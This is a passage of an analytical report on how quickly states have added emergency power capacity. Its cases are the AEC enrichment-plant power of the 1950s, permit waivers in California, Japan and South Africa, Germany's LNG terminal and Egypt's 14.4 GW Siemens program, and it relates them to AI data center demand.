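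The press treated the construction of Shawnee and Joppa as a race between public and private enterprise. Joppa had planned to start three months before Shawnee, but TVA's Shawnee plant started first. In a lecture reported by Time, TVA's chairman, Gordon Clapp, said that TVA had started its first unit 27 months after construction began, while Joppa's smokestacks were "still clean and cold." Joppa's estimated cost had risen from $126 to $184 per kilowatt. In July 1953 its owners ended their contract with the engineering firm Ebasco and reorganized the work.

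Clapp was not neutral, but he admitted that both projects had received equipment late, had labor trouble and missed their original dates. According to the National Park Service's history, TVA finished on time and within budget. Clapp's account of the delay is more credible because he had good reason to leave it out. He also said TVA was well within its estimate of $147.50 per kilowatt. All ten units ultimately cost $216.5 million, or about $160 per kilowatt, though the later units may account for the difference.

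The enrichment plants had similar trouble. The AEC reported in December 1952 that late materials and equipment were still slowing its 1950 program, although labor stoppages at Paducah had recently decreased. A long strike at the American Locomotive Company's factory in Dunkirk, New York, had also delayed equipment for the diffusion plants. At the AEC's request, the president invoked the Taft-Hartley Act, a 1947 labor law. A federal court ordered an end to the strike, and the employees went back to work.

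The program met its main dates despite these delays. According to the Department of Energy's *Portsmouth Plant History*, the contractor finished the Portsmouth plant in March 1956, six months early, for $750 million instead of the estimated $1.2 billion. The Atomic Energy Commission reported that by the end of June 1956 it had started up all the new facilities of the 1952 expansion.

Barton put the cost of Joppa and its lines at about $197 million and the cost of OVEC's plants and lines at $371 million. With Shawnee included, dedicated power cost about $785 million. That was nearly 40% of the $2.0 billion that the AEC expected in 1954 the Paducah and Portsmouth enrichment plants would cost.

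The program also needed a lot of labor and materials. Portsmouth alone employed as many as 22,500 construction workers in 1954. The Atomic Energy Commission's construction accounted for about 3.5% of all American construction spending in the year to June 1954, according to the commission's report for the second half of that year. TVA had to clad Shawnee in steel because the government was restricting the use of aluminum.

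### Share of national electricity

In a 1954 letter that Barton cites, the AEC estimated that the three enrichment plants would use 47.2 TWh a year at full capacity, an average of 5.4 GW. Their peak demand would have been only a little higher, because diffusion plants run at a nearly constant rate.

The letter's coal estimates can be used as a check. Portsmouth's power supply accounts for 6.3 million of the 18.3 million tons a year. If all the power plants burned about the same amount of coal per kilowatt-hour, Portsmouth's share would be 1.86 GW, close to the 1.8 GW in OVEC's contract.

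American power plants, including those owned by factories, generated roughly 700 TWh a year in 1956 and 1957, so the AEC's 47.2 TWh would have been 6.7% of the total. Richard Rhodes's history *Dark Sun*, as quoted in the reading notes *Making of the Atomic Bomb; Dark Sun*, gives the same percentage for the AEC's actual consumption by 1957. This supports the estimate only roughly, because Rhodes's figure covers the whole agency, including its plutonium plants, while the letter describes the enrichment plants at full capacity. American Heritage gives a share of at least 2.5% for 1953, so the AEC's share rose by about four percentage points in four years.

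The United States now generates roughly 4,500 TWh a year, an average of about 514 GW. The same 6.7% share would be 34 GW, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate of the power demand of all AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. An increase of four percentage points over four years would be about 21 GW, or 5 GW a year. These figures only scale the historical shares to today's grid, and a given share is not equally easy to supply on a small, fast-growing grid and a large, slow-growing one.

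The AEC also accounted for a much larger share of power use in TVA's region than nationally. Its portion of TVA's sales rose from under 14% in 1950 to 56% in 1956. TVA forecast that it would need to triple its capacity in four years, from 3,181 MW in 1952 to 9,600 MW in 1956, partly for the AEC and partly because households and industry were using more power. By late 1954, President Eisenhower wanted private companies to take over some of TVA's commitments. At his direction, the AEC signed a contract with a new company for 600 MW, to be delivered near Memphis by the fall of 1957. The government canceled the contract in 1955 after a political fight over public and private power.

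### Conditions that have changed

The AEC took its power from a grid that was already expanding quickly. American generation rose from about 390 TWh in 1950 to about 715 TWh in 1957, or 9% a year. Even at full capacity, the three enrichment plants would have needed only about a seventh of that increase. In recent years, American demand has grown by 2% to 3% a year. A new load of 6.7% would absorb two to three years of that growth.

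Utilities that expected demand to double within a decade had planning staffs, construction crews and regular suppliers. American companies made the turbines, with Westinghouse supplying Shawnee and General Electric supplying Joppa. Manufacturers no longer had to build turbines for a wartime fleet, which left more capacity for power plants, but the late deliveries at Shawnee and Joppa suggest that they still had little to spare. Today's turbine makers have longer order backlogs.

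The builders also faced few environmental rules. Federal agencies did not have to write environmental impact statements until the National Environmental Policy Act took effect in 1970, so the AEC could choose a site in August and start moving earth in November. The power plants burned coal without the pollution controls that the law now requires, and TVA's coal use rose from 1.2 million tons in 1950 to 12 million in 1955.

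### After the demand fell

Within ten years, Portsmouth and the other plants had made more enriched uranium than the weapons program needed. In the 1960s Portsmouth switched to making fuel for commercial nuclear reactors, but demand for that fuel later proved smaller than the government had expected. For fiscal year 1983 the Department of Energy, which had inherited the plants, had contracts for 3,165 MW from TVA but expected to take only 1,752 MW, according to GAO, the congressional audit office. Its contracted demand from OVEC had fallen to 785 MW.

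The government had guaranteed 25 years of purchases to get the Kyger Creek and Clifty Creek coal plants built quickly. OVEC's owners had agreed in 1953 to take any power that the government did not use, and other customers' demand had grown enough to absorb it. The government gave notice on its power contract in 2000, the Portsmouth plant stopped enriching uranium in 2001, and the contract ended in April 2003. The coal plants have supplied the sponsoring utilities since then, under an agreement that runs to 2040. E&E News' *Two 1950s coal plants defy financial gravity along the Ohio River* quotes an observer who considers that agreement the main reason the coal plants kept running.

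## Plants built after permits were waived: California, Japan and South Africa

The Atomic Energy Commission's builders faced few environmental rules, so their speed does not show how much time a modern state would save by suspending such rules. California in 2001 and Japan in 2011 suspended them during power shortages. In both places, some small gas plants were running within four months of approval or announcement, but plants built under the waivers added less than 0.7 GW in California and at most 2.8 GW in Japan. Users in both places freed more capacity by cutting demand. South Africa began an emergency purchase of 2 GW in 2020 but still required the projects to get environmental and port approvals, and after three years it had no power from them.

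| Program | Count starts | Capacity sought | Running after 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 21-day permits | March 2001 | 1,000 MW | 360 MW | 684 MW | 684 MW |
| Japan, Tokyo's emergency units | April 2011 | Enough to replace wrecked units | At least 256 MW | At least 256 MW, plus 253 MW just retired | Up to 2,590 MW |
| South Africa, emergency purchase | August 2020 | 2,000 MW | 0 | 0 | 0 |

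(The Japanese figures are limits, because Tokyo's utility published start dates for only a few of its units.)

### California's 21-day permits

Between 1991 and 1995, California was debating whether to open its electricity market to competition. Its private utilities did not know whether they could keep new plants or recover their cost, and they applied to build only one. The legislature voted to open the market in 1996. Demand then grew quickly, and prices jumped in June 2000. Governor Gray Davis declared an emergency in January 2001. According to ENR's *California Pledges to Cut Red Tape*, he wanted 5,000 MW of new capacity by July, another 5,000 MW by 2002 and 20,000 MW by the summer of 2004. The plan included a target of 1,000 MW by September 30, 2001 from "peakers", small gas turbine plants that run when demand is highest.

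The California Energy Commission, which licenses the state's larger thermal power plants, normally took almost 17 months to approve one, according to the California State Auditor's *California Energy Commission* (2001). The governor's orders of February and March cut this to 21 days for peaking plants and renewable plants that could start by the end of September. The orders also suspended the state's environmental review law for these plants and gave analysts seven days to study each one, according to the California Planning & Development Report. The commission approved 11 projects totaling 926 MW, eight within 21 days and three in 23 to 28 days.

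By September 30, 450 MW of that was running, less than half the target. The total reached 684 MW in February 2002 and stopped there, according to the start dates in the California Energy Commission's *Status of All Projects* (2015). Two projects account for the whole difference between approved and built capacity. The developer of a 62 MW plant at Chula Vista suspended it for financial reasons. *Emergency peaker plant permitting project ends in California* (de Rouffignac, 2002) reported that the developer of the other, a 180 MW plant at a prison in San Bernardino County, could not raise the money.

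Crews began work the day after each approval. The first plant, the 90 MW Larkspur plant in San Diego County, was running 103 days later. Most of the others took between 107 and 159 days, though two took more than eight months. These times understate how long the projects took, because many of the developers had started well before the orders. The state's grid operator, the California ISO, had asked for bids in August 2000, and six of the nine sites appear in the contracts it then negotiated. Larkspur therefore took about ten months from bid to operation, with its permit coming partway through.

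Larger plants supplied more of that summer's new power. Three plants totaling 1,415 MW opened between late June and early July, all approved by the commission before the emergency. The two biggest, Sutter and Los Medanos, had been under construction for 22 to 24 months. If the state had issued their permits on the day it declared the emergency, these two would have opened around the end of 2002. The state could speed up the last months of such projects, and it offered owners a bonus for finishing by July. But by the end of July, California had added only about 1,330 MW from all sources, roughly a quarter of the governor's goal.

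Once the 21-day process was in place, a lack of financing delayed more capacity than permitting did. The California ISO had signed contracts for 30 peaker projects, totaling 1,324 MW, that paid developers a fixed sum to be available in the summers of 2001 to 2003. After rating agencies downgraded the two largest utilities early in 2001, lenders no longer trusted the ISO as a buyer. The *First Quarterly Report of the California Independent System Operator Corporation* (2001) shows 145 MW running under those contracts on September 1. That figure excludes 17 projects that had moved to contracts with a state agency, some of which were already operating.

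Developers also doubted that high prices would last. Partly for that reason, their usable bids averaged $191 a year for each kilowatt of capacity, although the ISO calculated that a new peaker needed $125. By January 2002, the spot price had fallen from more than $100 per megawatt-hour to a little over $20, and developers had withdrawn 1,591 MW of proposed peakers. California had waived the permit but offered most projects no guarantee comparable to the Atomic Energy Commission's 25-year purchase guarantee.

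Air pollution rules were a separate obstacle. A new plant had to offset its emissions by paying for reductions elsewhere, and in several districts few reductions were for sale. Some existing peaker plants were also about to reach the limits on operating hours in their permits. The governor ordered air districts to relax these limits in return for a fee, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature. Limits on hours matter little for a plant that runs on hot afternoons, but they would prevent a plant from supplying a data center all year.

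The state also tried two milder reforms, but only the process that removed most of the studies produced power quickly in 2001. A six-month process had approved no plants by the end of July. It required developers to complete the usual environmental and grid studies before applying instead of afterward, and some preferred the ordinary 12-month process. A four-month process had approved one 51 MW plant, which then stalled in a dispute with San Francisco over the site.

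Opponents sued over the suspension of environmental law, but too late to stop the peakers. An appeals court ruled that the governor's order had overridden the law while the order was in force, according to the California Planning & Development Report's *Executive Order Overrides Normal Power Plant Reviews* (2004). The case concerned Metcalf, a 600 MW plant in San Jose that the commission had approved in September 2001. The plant did not start operating until May 2005.

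Californians did the most to prevent blackouts in summer 2001 by using less electricity. Goldman, Eto and Barbose, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimated that customers cut peak demand by 3,000 to 5,500 MW, seven to twelve times the capacity of the emergency peakers then running. The ISO had warned of a shortage of 600 to 3,700 MW, according to the Oil & Gas Journal. The customers' savings were enough to cover most or all of that shortage, while the peakers alone could not have covered even 600 MW.

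Berkeley Lab's *California Consumers Kept Lights on During Electricity Crisis by Conserving and Investing* (2002) reports little support for De Rouffignac's view that a slumping economy was partly responsible for the drop in electricity use. The state's economy grew by an estimated 2.3% that year, and summer temperatures at 122 weather stations were almost the same as in 2000. Customers were responding to higher prices, a publicity campaign and a 20% rebate for using 20% less. Only 25% to 30% of the reduction came from efficient equipment and on-site generation, which would last for years. The rest came from changes in habits, which people could reverse once they stopped worrying about blackouts.

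### Japan's emergency turbines

The earthquake and tsunami of March 11, 2011 wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and damaged other power stations that supplied Tokyo. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had to prepare for summer demand, which had peaked at 60 GW the year before.

On April 4, the environment and industry ministries agreed that TEPCO could install replacement units without a formal environmental assessment. They used a disaster clause in the assessment law that no government had used before, according to *Reduced EIA Procedure after Great East Japan Earthquake*. Japan's Ministry of the Environment (2011) limited the exemption to units on the grounds of TEPCO's existing power stations that would start within about three years. TEPCO still had to predict the environmental effects as well as it could, explain them to residents before starting work, and monitor pollution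 afterwards. The ministry later gave Tohoku Electric the same exemption, and ended it for both companies in March 2012.

TEPCO avoided several delays by building only at existing power stations. It already owned the land, and it chose stations with enough fuel supply and transmission capacity for the extra units, so the new plants did not have to wait for a grid connection. Japan's experience shows how fast a utility can add generators to a working power station, but it is little help in estimating how long a new site would take.

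TEPCO bought or borrowed whatever generators it could find. TEPCO's *Emergency installment of new power supply facilities* lists more than 300 at eight stations, including 102 gas engines of 1.1 MW each at Sodegaura and 183 small diesel engines at Hitachinaka. The unit sizes add up to about 2.8 GW. (The published totals for the Chiba and Kashima stations are too low by a factor of ten because of misplaced decimal points.) Six large gas turbines at Chiba and Kashima account for 1.8 GW of the 2.8 GW, but it is unclear how many were running in the first summer. TEPCO retired the Hitachinaka engines at the end of March 2012, within a year of the exemption.

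Two of the turbines came from Thailand, where the state utility EGAT had three generators standing idle. Antara (2011) reported that Thailand would lend them to Japan for five years, and TEPCO paid nothing for them. On April 21, TEPCO announced that it would install one at its Ohi station in Tokyo and expected to start it in July. TEPCO's *Summary of Emergency Power Source Equipment Donation from EGAT* reports that the 128 MW turbine started on August 11, eight days after the other one started at Kawasaki. That was a few weeks late but only five months after the earthquake. The loan resembles the wartime transfer of the Long Beach turbines. The South Korean manufacturer Hyundai Heavy Industries also supplied four small diesel engines.

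TEPCO also repaired damaged thermal plants, restarted others that had been idle for years and encouraged factories to run their own generators, according to Japan's Cabinet Secretariat (2011). On August 18, the hottest day of the summer, it had 54.6 GW of supply, including every emergency unit then running. That was 5.4 GW less than the previous year's peak demand.

Demand that day reached 49.2 GW, a fall of 10.8 GW (18%), according to TEPCO's *The Supply and Demand Result for the summer of 2011* (2011). The drop was almost four times the capacity of the entire emergency list. The government had ordered customers with contracts of 500 kW or more to limit their use at peak hours. Large customers accounted for about 6 GW of the reduction, according to TEPCO's *The breakdown of electricity consumption on the date with the peak demand* (2011).

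Economists at the Japanese bank MUFG (2011) estimated how much of this was due to the order by comparing the regions under it with the rest of the country. After adjusting for milder weather, they found that customers under the order had saved about 16% and customers elsewhere about 5%. They attributed the difference, a little over 10 percentage points, to the mandatory limits. On a 60 GW system that is roughly 6 GW, which agrees well with TEPCO's figure for large customers. The comparison probably overstates the order's effect somewhat, because people around Tokyo had lived through planned blackouts that spring and had more reason to save voluntarily.

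Japanese factories kept most of their output, and industrial production rose in both July and August. MUFG inferred that factories mainly moved work to weekends, nights and early mornings, and that offices used less lighting and cooling. The cuts therefore reduced peak demand much more than total energy use. A state could free capacity for data centers in the same way, but the centers run day and night, so power plants would have to burn more fuel in off-peak hours.

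### South Africa's emergency purchase

South Africa's state utility, Eskom, could not meet demand and had been cutting off customers in rotation. In August 2020 the energy ministry invited bids for 2,000 MW that could start quickly and run on demand. According to *Risk Mitigation Independent Power Producer Procurement Programme, South Africa* (Barradas, 2026), the ministry chose eight projects in March 2021 and three more that June, with a combined capacity of 1,996 MW. Karpowership, a Turkish company that moors floating gas power plants in harbors, won 1,220 MW of that capacity under 20-year contracts.

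The ministry sped up the purchase but not the approvals the projects needed. Each project needed an environmental permit, a grid connection and a contract with Eskom, and the ships also needed permission from the port authority. Lenders would not commit without these. The ministry gave projects until July 31, 2021 to secure financing. Before that date, the energy minister, Gwede Mantashe, hinted that the deadline could be eased, according to Argus' *Karpowership races to make South African bid deadline*, and the ministry later extended it several times. DNG Energy, a losing bidder, claimed in court that officials had rigged the bidding in favor of Karpowership. TechCentral reported that the lawsuit and environmental challenges kept banks from backing the projects.

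Karpowership and two other projects missed the last deadline, in December 2023, and Eskom withdrew Karpowership's access to the grid, according to Energy Connects' *Eskom Ends Grid Access for Karpowership*. The company's South African subsidiaries later went into liquidation, and in July 2025 a court canceled its generation licenses. A floating power plant should be one of the fastest sources of supply because it is already built, but in this case supplying the machines was easier than the rest of the project.

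The first emergency power came from three solar and battery plants at Kenhardt in the Northern Cape. Mantashe (2023), in *Remarks by the Honourable Minister of Mineral Resources and Energy*, said that construction had started in July 2022 and that two of the three plants had begun commercial operation in November 2023. The developer needed about 16 months to build them, but 23 months had already passed between the request for bids and the start of construction. Together the three plants supply 150 MW on demand from 540 MW of solar panels and 225 MW of batteries. Two more projects, totaling 130 MW, had started operating by mid-2026. Almost six years after the request, the emergency purchase had delivered 280 MW, or 14% of the capacity chosen.

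President Cyril Ramaphosa declared a national state of disaster over the electricity shortage in February 2023. The declaration allowed ministers to make emergency regulations, but his government ended the state of disaster eight weeks later, in early April, too soon for anyone to build a power station. Kenhardt was already under construction by then, and the declaration did not rescue the projects that still lacked financing.

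Households and businesses added capacity much faster. Eskom estimated that South Africans had 2,264 MW of rooftop solar panels in July 2022 and 4,411 MW in June 2023, according to The Citizen's *Eskom reckons there's 4 400MW of rooftop solar installed in SA* (2023). By February 2024 the estimate was 5,440 MW, a gain of about 3,200 MW of nameplate capacity in 19 months. These figures are approximate because Eskom infers them by comparing demand on sunny and cloudy days. Creamer's *Missed opportunity* (2026) describes a survey in which 3,495 MW of rooftop panels generated about 6 TWh in a year, a capacity factor of 20%. At that rate, the new panels produced about 620 MW on average, more than twice the output of the emergency projects, but nothing at night.

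The government relaxed licensing for private power plants in 2021 and later abolished it, but this contributed little to the boom among homes and shops, because plants of up to 1 MW were already exempt. Home and shop owners were trying to escape the power cuts, and could order panels without asking a ministry, a bank consortium or a port authority.

The reform mattered more for large private plants, but those took years. Ten of them, totaling 1,046 MW, began commercial operation in the first half of 2026, mostly to supply mines and factories over Eskom's lines, according to Energize's *IPP capacity reaches record high* (2026). That is already far more than the emergency purchase has delivered. With the license requirement gone, the researchers who track these projects expect further growth to depend more on new transmission lines than on developers' interest.

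### A German gas terminal

Permits can also delay the fuel for a new plant. Germany lost most of its Russian gas in 2022 and had no terminal for importing liquefied gas by ship. Parliament passed the LNG Acceleration Act in May, about a week after its first reading, and the law took effect on June 1. It allowed authorities to skip the environmental impact assessment and public hearings, shortened the time for objections and let builders start early, according to Bird & Bird's *Hydrogen infrastructure on a detour* (2022). Crews at Wilhelmshaven finished the pier, pipelines and power lines in 194 days, according to Energy Connects' *Germany launches first new floating LNG terminal in record time*. The equipment that turns the liquid back into gas was already aboard a ship, which only had to sail there and dock. A determined state can therefore connect a new fuel supply in about the time it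 takes to install small turbines, if the most complicated equipment already exists.

### What permits alone explain

California's figures allow a rough estimate of how much time a waiver saves. A small gas plant there would normally have needed 17 months for approval and three and a half to nine months for construction. The emergency process cut approval to about three weeks, which reduced the total by 60% to 80%. A plant the size of Los Medanos took 22 months to build, so the same waiver would have reduced its total by only about 40%. Both estimates assume that the developer has the turbines and the money on the day of approval.

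The waiver can also determine whether a plant gets built. The peakers that the commission approved in April 2001 would have received their permits in mid-2002 under the ordinary schedule. Prices had collapsed by then, and the developers might well have given up. The waiver could therefore account for all 684 MW, even though it did not change how the plants were built.

However, waiving permits does not supply turbines or financing. California's developers could get small turbines, but a quarter of the approved capacity failed for lack of money. TEPCO could pay for its machines and found some of them idle abroad. South Africa resolved neither permits nor financing, so we cannot tell from its failure whether resolving only one would have been enough. The United States has waived permits since 2025, and AI companies have installed turbines beside their data centers. Both involve more power than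 the earlier cases and a much tighter turbine market.

The small scale of these cases is another reason for caution. California's emergency peakers combined could not have run the largest AI site of November 2026, which had more than 1 GW of computing equipment. The plants were small and came from existing stocks or production, which a program ten times larger would have exhausted sooner.

Any collection of cases may look too good, because people may remember the fast projects and forget the ones that failed. California's records include the failures, and counting withdrawn projects, developers built about 30% of the peaker capacity they had proposed. South Africa has delivered 14% of the capacity it selected. There is no similar record of what TEPCO planned and abandoned, so Japan's result may look better than it was. A forecast of what an emergency program would deliver should start from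 these completion rates. An upper bound can use the fastest projects, such as Larkspur and the Thai turbines, but only for as much capacity as a state can find machines for.

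## Egypt's 14.4 gigawatts of gas plants, 2015–2018

Egypt obtained generating equipment for far more capacity than California or Japan did. In June 2015 its government ordered three gas-fired power plants of 4.8 GW each from the German manufacturer Siemens, and by July 2018 all 14.4 GW were connected to the grid. No other gas program of this size appears to have been completed faster. Siemens advertises a time of 27.5 months, but nearly 38 months passed between the contract and the announcement of completion.

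### Blackouts and a direct award

Power cuts in Egypt became longer and more frequent from 2010. By the summer of 2014, the country's 30 GW of power plants were delivering only 70% of their capacity, according to Siemens' *The Egypt Megaproject*. Power Progress' *Siemens ‘Megaproject’ Comes Alive* (2018) describes an almost total blackout that September.

The Middle East Institute traces much of the shortage to the aftermath of the 2011 uprising. The government could no longer pay the companies that produced its gas, so they stopped work, and international banks would not lend it money for new plants. Operators canceled maintenance to keep the old plants running, and attackers targeted transmission towers. Building new plants could solve only some of these problems.

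Siemens and the government agreed on the outline of a deal in March 2015, at an investment conference in Sharm el-Sheikh, and signed the final contracts on June 3. The company's chief executive, Joe Kaeser, said he had negotiated with President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, "who drove a hard bargain" (Rohan, *Siemens inks US$10.5B power plant deal with Egypt*). Egypt put its other thermal power projects of the time out to tender, according to the *Power Sector Cooperation Planning Survey in Arab Republic of Egypt* (2018) by Japan's development agency, JICA. One of those projects, a privately financed gas plant at Dairut, attracted 19 bidders and was supposed to start in 2017, but slow negotiations pushed the date back to 2022.

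Egypt skipped the tender, so it had no rival bids to check the price against. Siemens' Middle East chief told The National that Egypt was paying less than $500 per kilowatt, compared with $700 to $900 for earlier projects (The National's *Pricing and speed of Siemens deal shakes up Egypt’s energy sector*). His company was the seller, but his figure for Egypt is consistent with the total price of €6 billion for 14.4 GW, which works out to €417 per kilowatt, or about $470 at the exchange rate of the time.

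### The emergency units of 2015

The three big plants could not supply power in the summer of 2015, so the government also bought small gas turbines under a separate "fast track" plan. JICA's list adds up to about 4 GW, after removing what seems to be a duplicate entry for a 1,000 MW plant at Assiut. The turbines included 14 mobile units of 25 MW each, and many were installed at existing power stations, as TEPCO's emergency units had been. At Attaka, near Suez, Siemens and the Egyptian contractor Elsewedy Electric installed four turbines totaling 650 MW in six months, and the first was generating after 159 days. Orascom Construction (2015), another Egyptian contractor, added 925 MW at three sites in May and June.

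These units, along with repairs and imported fuel, probably did more to end the blackouts than the big plants did. Grid controllers told JICA's team that no supply shortage had caused an outage for two years, which JICA credits to the rapid addition of about 5 GW from the fast-track plan and other sources. MEED's *Egypt tackles energy crisis* (December 2015) forecast a surplus of up to 15% by the end of 2016, with regular shipments of liquefied gas relieving the fuel shortage. The first Siemens capacity was not due until the following summer.

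Emad Ghaly, who ran Siemens in Egypt, credited his company's plants with giving the country a power reserve, which he said it lacked until their first 4.8 GW arrived (The Jakarta Post's *Egypt eyes power self-sufficiency with megaproject* (2017)). A source at the national control center instead attributed a 4 GW surplus to maintenance of older plants and to the emergency program (Egypt Oil & Gas' *Egypt witness electricity surplus up to 4000MW*).

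### Twelve blocks at once

Beni Suef lies on the Nile south of Cairo, Burullus on the Mediterranean coast, and New Capital in the desert east of Cairo. Each plant has four identical combined-cycle blocks of 1,200 MW. In each block, the exhaust from two 400 MW gas turbines boils water for a steam turbine that supplies another 400 MW.

One such block typically takes about 30 months to build, according to Siemens' *Completion of world's largest combined cycle power plants in record time* (2018). Egypt's twelve blocks took about as long, and the project set its record by building them at the same time. At Burullus, construction began in October 2015, and all four blocks were feeding the grid by May 9, 2018, about 31 months later, according to Orascom Construction (2018).

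Repeating one design made that manageable. Engineers designed all three plants in less than three months. Factories in Germany, the United States, Austria and elsewhere then had 18 months to make 24 gas turbines, 12 steam turbines and 36 generators. The machines were identical, but each site needed different work. Burullus stands on soft, salty ground and needed more than 12,000 piles. At Beni Suef, crews had to level a rocky slope with a 45-meter drop, and dug out 1.8 million cubic meters in 150 days. New Capital has no water nearby, so its steam turbines use air-cooled condensers.

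Building in parallel also requires more workers at once. At one point 24,500 people, 95% of them Egyptian, were working on the three sites, or about 1,700 per gigawatt. Siemens had to import trucks and lifting equipment for the heaviest loads. Skilled workers were harder to find, and the builders of Beni Suef set up a welding school that certified 186 welders (Power Progress, *Siemens Committed To Egypt And Middle East*, 2018).

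A gas turbine can run before its steam section is built if its exhaust goes straight up a bypass stack. This arrangement, called simple cycle, gave Egypt a third of the final capacity early. The first gas turbine arrived in March 2016, and twelve were running by the end of January 2017. The first steam turbine had left its factory in Mülheim only in December 2016 (Siemens, 2018). But without the steam turbine, a block generates 800 MW instead of 1,200 MW from the same gas, so its efficiency falls from about 61% to 41%.

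### Borrowing on Germany's credit

Egypt could not have borrowed so much so cheaply on its own. The lenders relied on two state-backed export-credit agencies, Germany's Euler Hermes and Italy's SACE, which insure banks in case foreign buyers of German or Italian exports fail to pay. Egypt's finance ministry also guaranteed the loans. Seventeen banks joined the international part of the financing, at a rate that The National describes as well below that on Egyptian government bonds. The loans came to a reported €4.1 billion, about two-thirds of the contract price, with 15 years to repay and no repayments in the first three (MEED's *German banks finance record power deal in Egypt*).

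Egypt took on its builders' risk by guaranteeing the debt, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission had promised to buy the power. Germany and Italy shared Egypt's risk.

### When the clock started

Siemens announced that the plants were completed in 27.5 months but did not say when that period began. *The Egypt Megaproject* counts it from "financial close" in one place and from the signing of the contract in another. Financial close is when a project has met the lenders' conditions and can draw on its loans. Beni Suef reached it on December 30, 2015, and the other two plants on March 31, 2016.

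Only the second date fits, because 27.5 months before the announcement in late July 2018 was early April 2016. The program took almost 38 months from the signing of the contract and almost 31 months from Beni Suef's own financial close.

The later date has a basis in the contract, since Siemens (2015) had promised the full 14.4 GW within 38 months of financial close and the arrival of advance payments. The company therefore finished about ten months early. But by April 2016 crews had been working at Burullus for six months and the first turbine was in Egypt. A state estimating how long such a program takes from the decision to build should use 38 months and add some time for negotiation, since the outline deal dates from March 2015.

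Siemens measures its other record from the signing of the contract. In a statement dated January 31, 2017, almost 20 months after the signing, Siemens (2017) reported 4.8 GW "only 18 months" after the contract.

| Months after contract | Date | Connected (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | June 2016 | 0 |
| 18 | December 2016 | Up to 4.8 (4.8 by the end of January) |
| 24 | June 2017 | 5.2 to 5.6 |
| 36 | June 2018 | 13.6 |
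| 37 | July 2018 | 14.4 |

The range for June 2017 comes from two reports on units about to be connected. Enterprise's *Siemens to connect 400 MW from Burullus plant within days* (2017) gives an expected total of 5.2 GW, and Egypt Oil & Gas' *Siemens to connect 800MW to national grid* gives 5.6 GW. The 13.6 GW figure comes from the electricity minister, as reported in Amwal Al Ghad's *Siemens plants capacities will be completely connected to national grid end-June* (2018).

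Capacity barely grew in the first half of 2017, then rose by at least 8 GW in the next twelve months as the remaining gas turbines and most of the steam turbines started up. According to Egypt Oil & Gas, the newly connected units stood unused in the spring of 2017 because the country already had about 1 GW of spare capacity.

### A manufacturer short of orders

Egypt had 35.2 GW of installed capacity at the end of June 2015, according to JICA, including the emergency units that were ready by then. The three plants added 41% to that. (Siemens' figure of 45% implies a base of 32 GW, roughly the capacity in 2014.) The 41% increase works out to about 11% a year over the 38 months, twice the growth rate of American utilities during the Second World War.

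The order was much smaller relative to Siemens's manufacturing capacity. The company could produce about 150 power-plant turbines a year, an executive said in November 2017 (AJOT's *Siemens Slashes Jobs Amid Double-Whammy Power, Wind Slumps* (2017)). Making 24 in 18 months means 16 a year, or 11% of that capacity. The same executive expected worldwide demand to average 111 turbines a year from 2018 to 2020, down from 249 in 2011. Siemens estimated worldwide capacity for making large gas turbines at about 400 a year, so roughly three-quarters of it would have no orders.

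Spare capacity in turbine manufacturing helps explain both the price and the delivery dates of the Egyptian contract. The contract gave a much-needed boost to a struggling Siemens division, according to GAFI's *Siemens signs 8 billion euro power deal with Egypt* (2015). German unions refused to discuss closing factories while workers were still completing the order. In November 2017, Siemens announced 6,100 job cuts to reduce overcapacity in turbine manufacturing (The Wall Street Journal's *Siemens Retreats From Old Energy*).

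The annual totals may overstate how easily Siemens could fill the order, because they cover all of its power-plant turbines and Egypt bought the largest type. By late 2018 Siemens had sold about 90 turbines of that class worldwide, more than a quarter of them to Egypt. Even so, no other customer seems to have had to give up its place in the queue, as one would in today's market.

For the same reason, Egypt's 41% is a poor guide for a larger country. The United States has roughly 1,300 GW of capacity, and adding 41% with such blocks would take almost 900 gas turbines. At their 2017 capacity, all the world's factories together would have needed more than two years to make them.

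### Surplus, debt and a shortage of gas

The plants also needed new transmission lines and gas pipelines. Egypt had 18 substations at 500 kilovolts, the highest voltage for most of its lines, until 2014, and expected to finish 11 more by early 2019, according to Watani. Siemens built six of them under a separate €238 million contract, also financed mostly by foreign loans with German cover (EnterpriseAM). Three were ready in time for the first 4.8 GW. The state gas company laid six high-pressure pipelines totaling 126.5 km (EGAS 2019) and increased gas deliveries to the power sector.

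Local networks did not keep up with generation. Between 2014 and 2020, generating capacity grew by 85%, but the number of transformers grew by only 21%, according to *Egypt spends billions on electricity surplus* (Yaqoub, 2022). A villager in the Nile Delta told Yaqoub that he still lost power for up to ten hours on some summer days, and blamed a lack of transformers.

By mid-2020 Egypt had 59.5 GW of capacity and a peak demand of no more than 31 GW. Marsad Omran (2017), an Egyptian urban research project, had already pointed out that peak demand was growing by 4% a year while the state utility increased its capacity by 12%. In July 2026 the peak was still only 38.8 GW (CairoScene, *No Load Shedding Planned as Power Demand Nears 39,000 MW*, 2026).

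The surplus was partly useful, because the new plants could replace older ones that burned much more fuel. The Siemens plants need a third less gas for the same electricity than Egypt's thermal plants did in 2014–15, when those averaged about 40% efficiency. Siemens estimated the savings at more than $1 billion a year. If that is right, they would cover the purchase price in about seven years, before interest.

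The state utility's debts nevertheless rose from 82 billion Egyptian pounds in 2014 to 282 billion in 2020, by Yaqoub's count. The borrowing paid for 38 new power plants, including these three. The pound also lost about half its value in late 2016, which made foreign loans much more expensive to repay. By 2023 the government was trying to sell at least one of the three plants to raise hard currency, according to the Middle East Institute. The plants' original price was only about 4% of Egypt's external debt, which was then close to $170 billion.

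Egypt eventually ran short of gas. At full output the three plants would burn about 57 million cubic meters a day, nearly a quarter of what the national gas network could carry in 2018. MEED's *Familiar realities threaten Egypt's energy ambitions* (2024) describes Egypt as having "come full circle" when the government resumed rolling blackouts in the summer of 2023. The country had more than enough power plants by then, but its domestic gas production had declined.

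Egypt now relies on imported gas. The petroleum ministry counted on floating liquefied gas terminals at Sokhna and Damietta to get through the summer of 2026 (Egypt Independent, *Egypt guarantees a summer free of power cuts*, 2026). In October, power stations were switching to fuel oil as gas prices rose (Egypt Independent, *Egypt turns to natural gas alternatives for powering electricity plants*, 2026). Oil had reached $110 a barrel, and the prime minister denied reports that the government was planning power cuts of six to eight hours a day (Egypt Independent, *Madbouly outlines 3 energy scenarios amid surging global oil prices*, 2026).

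## China after the shortages of 2021

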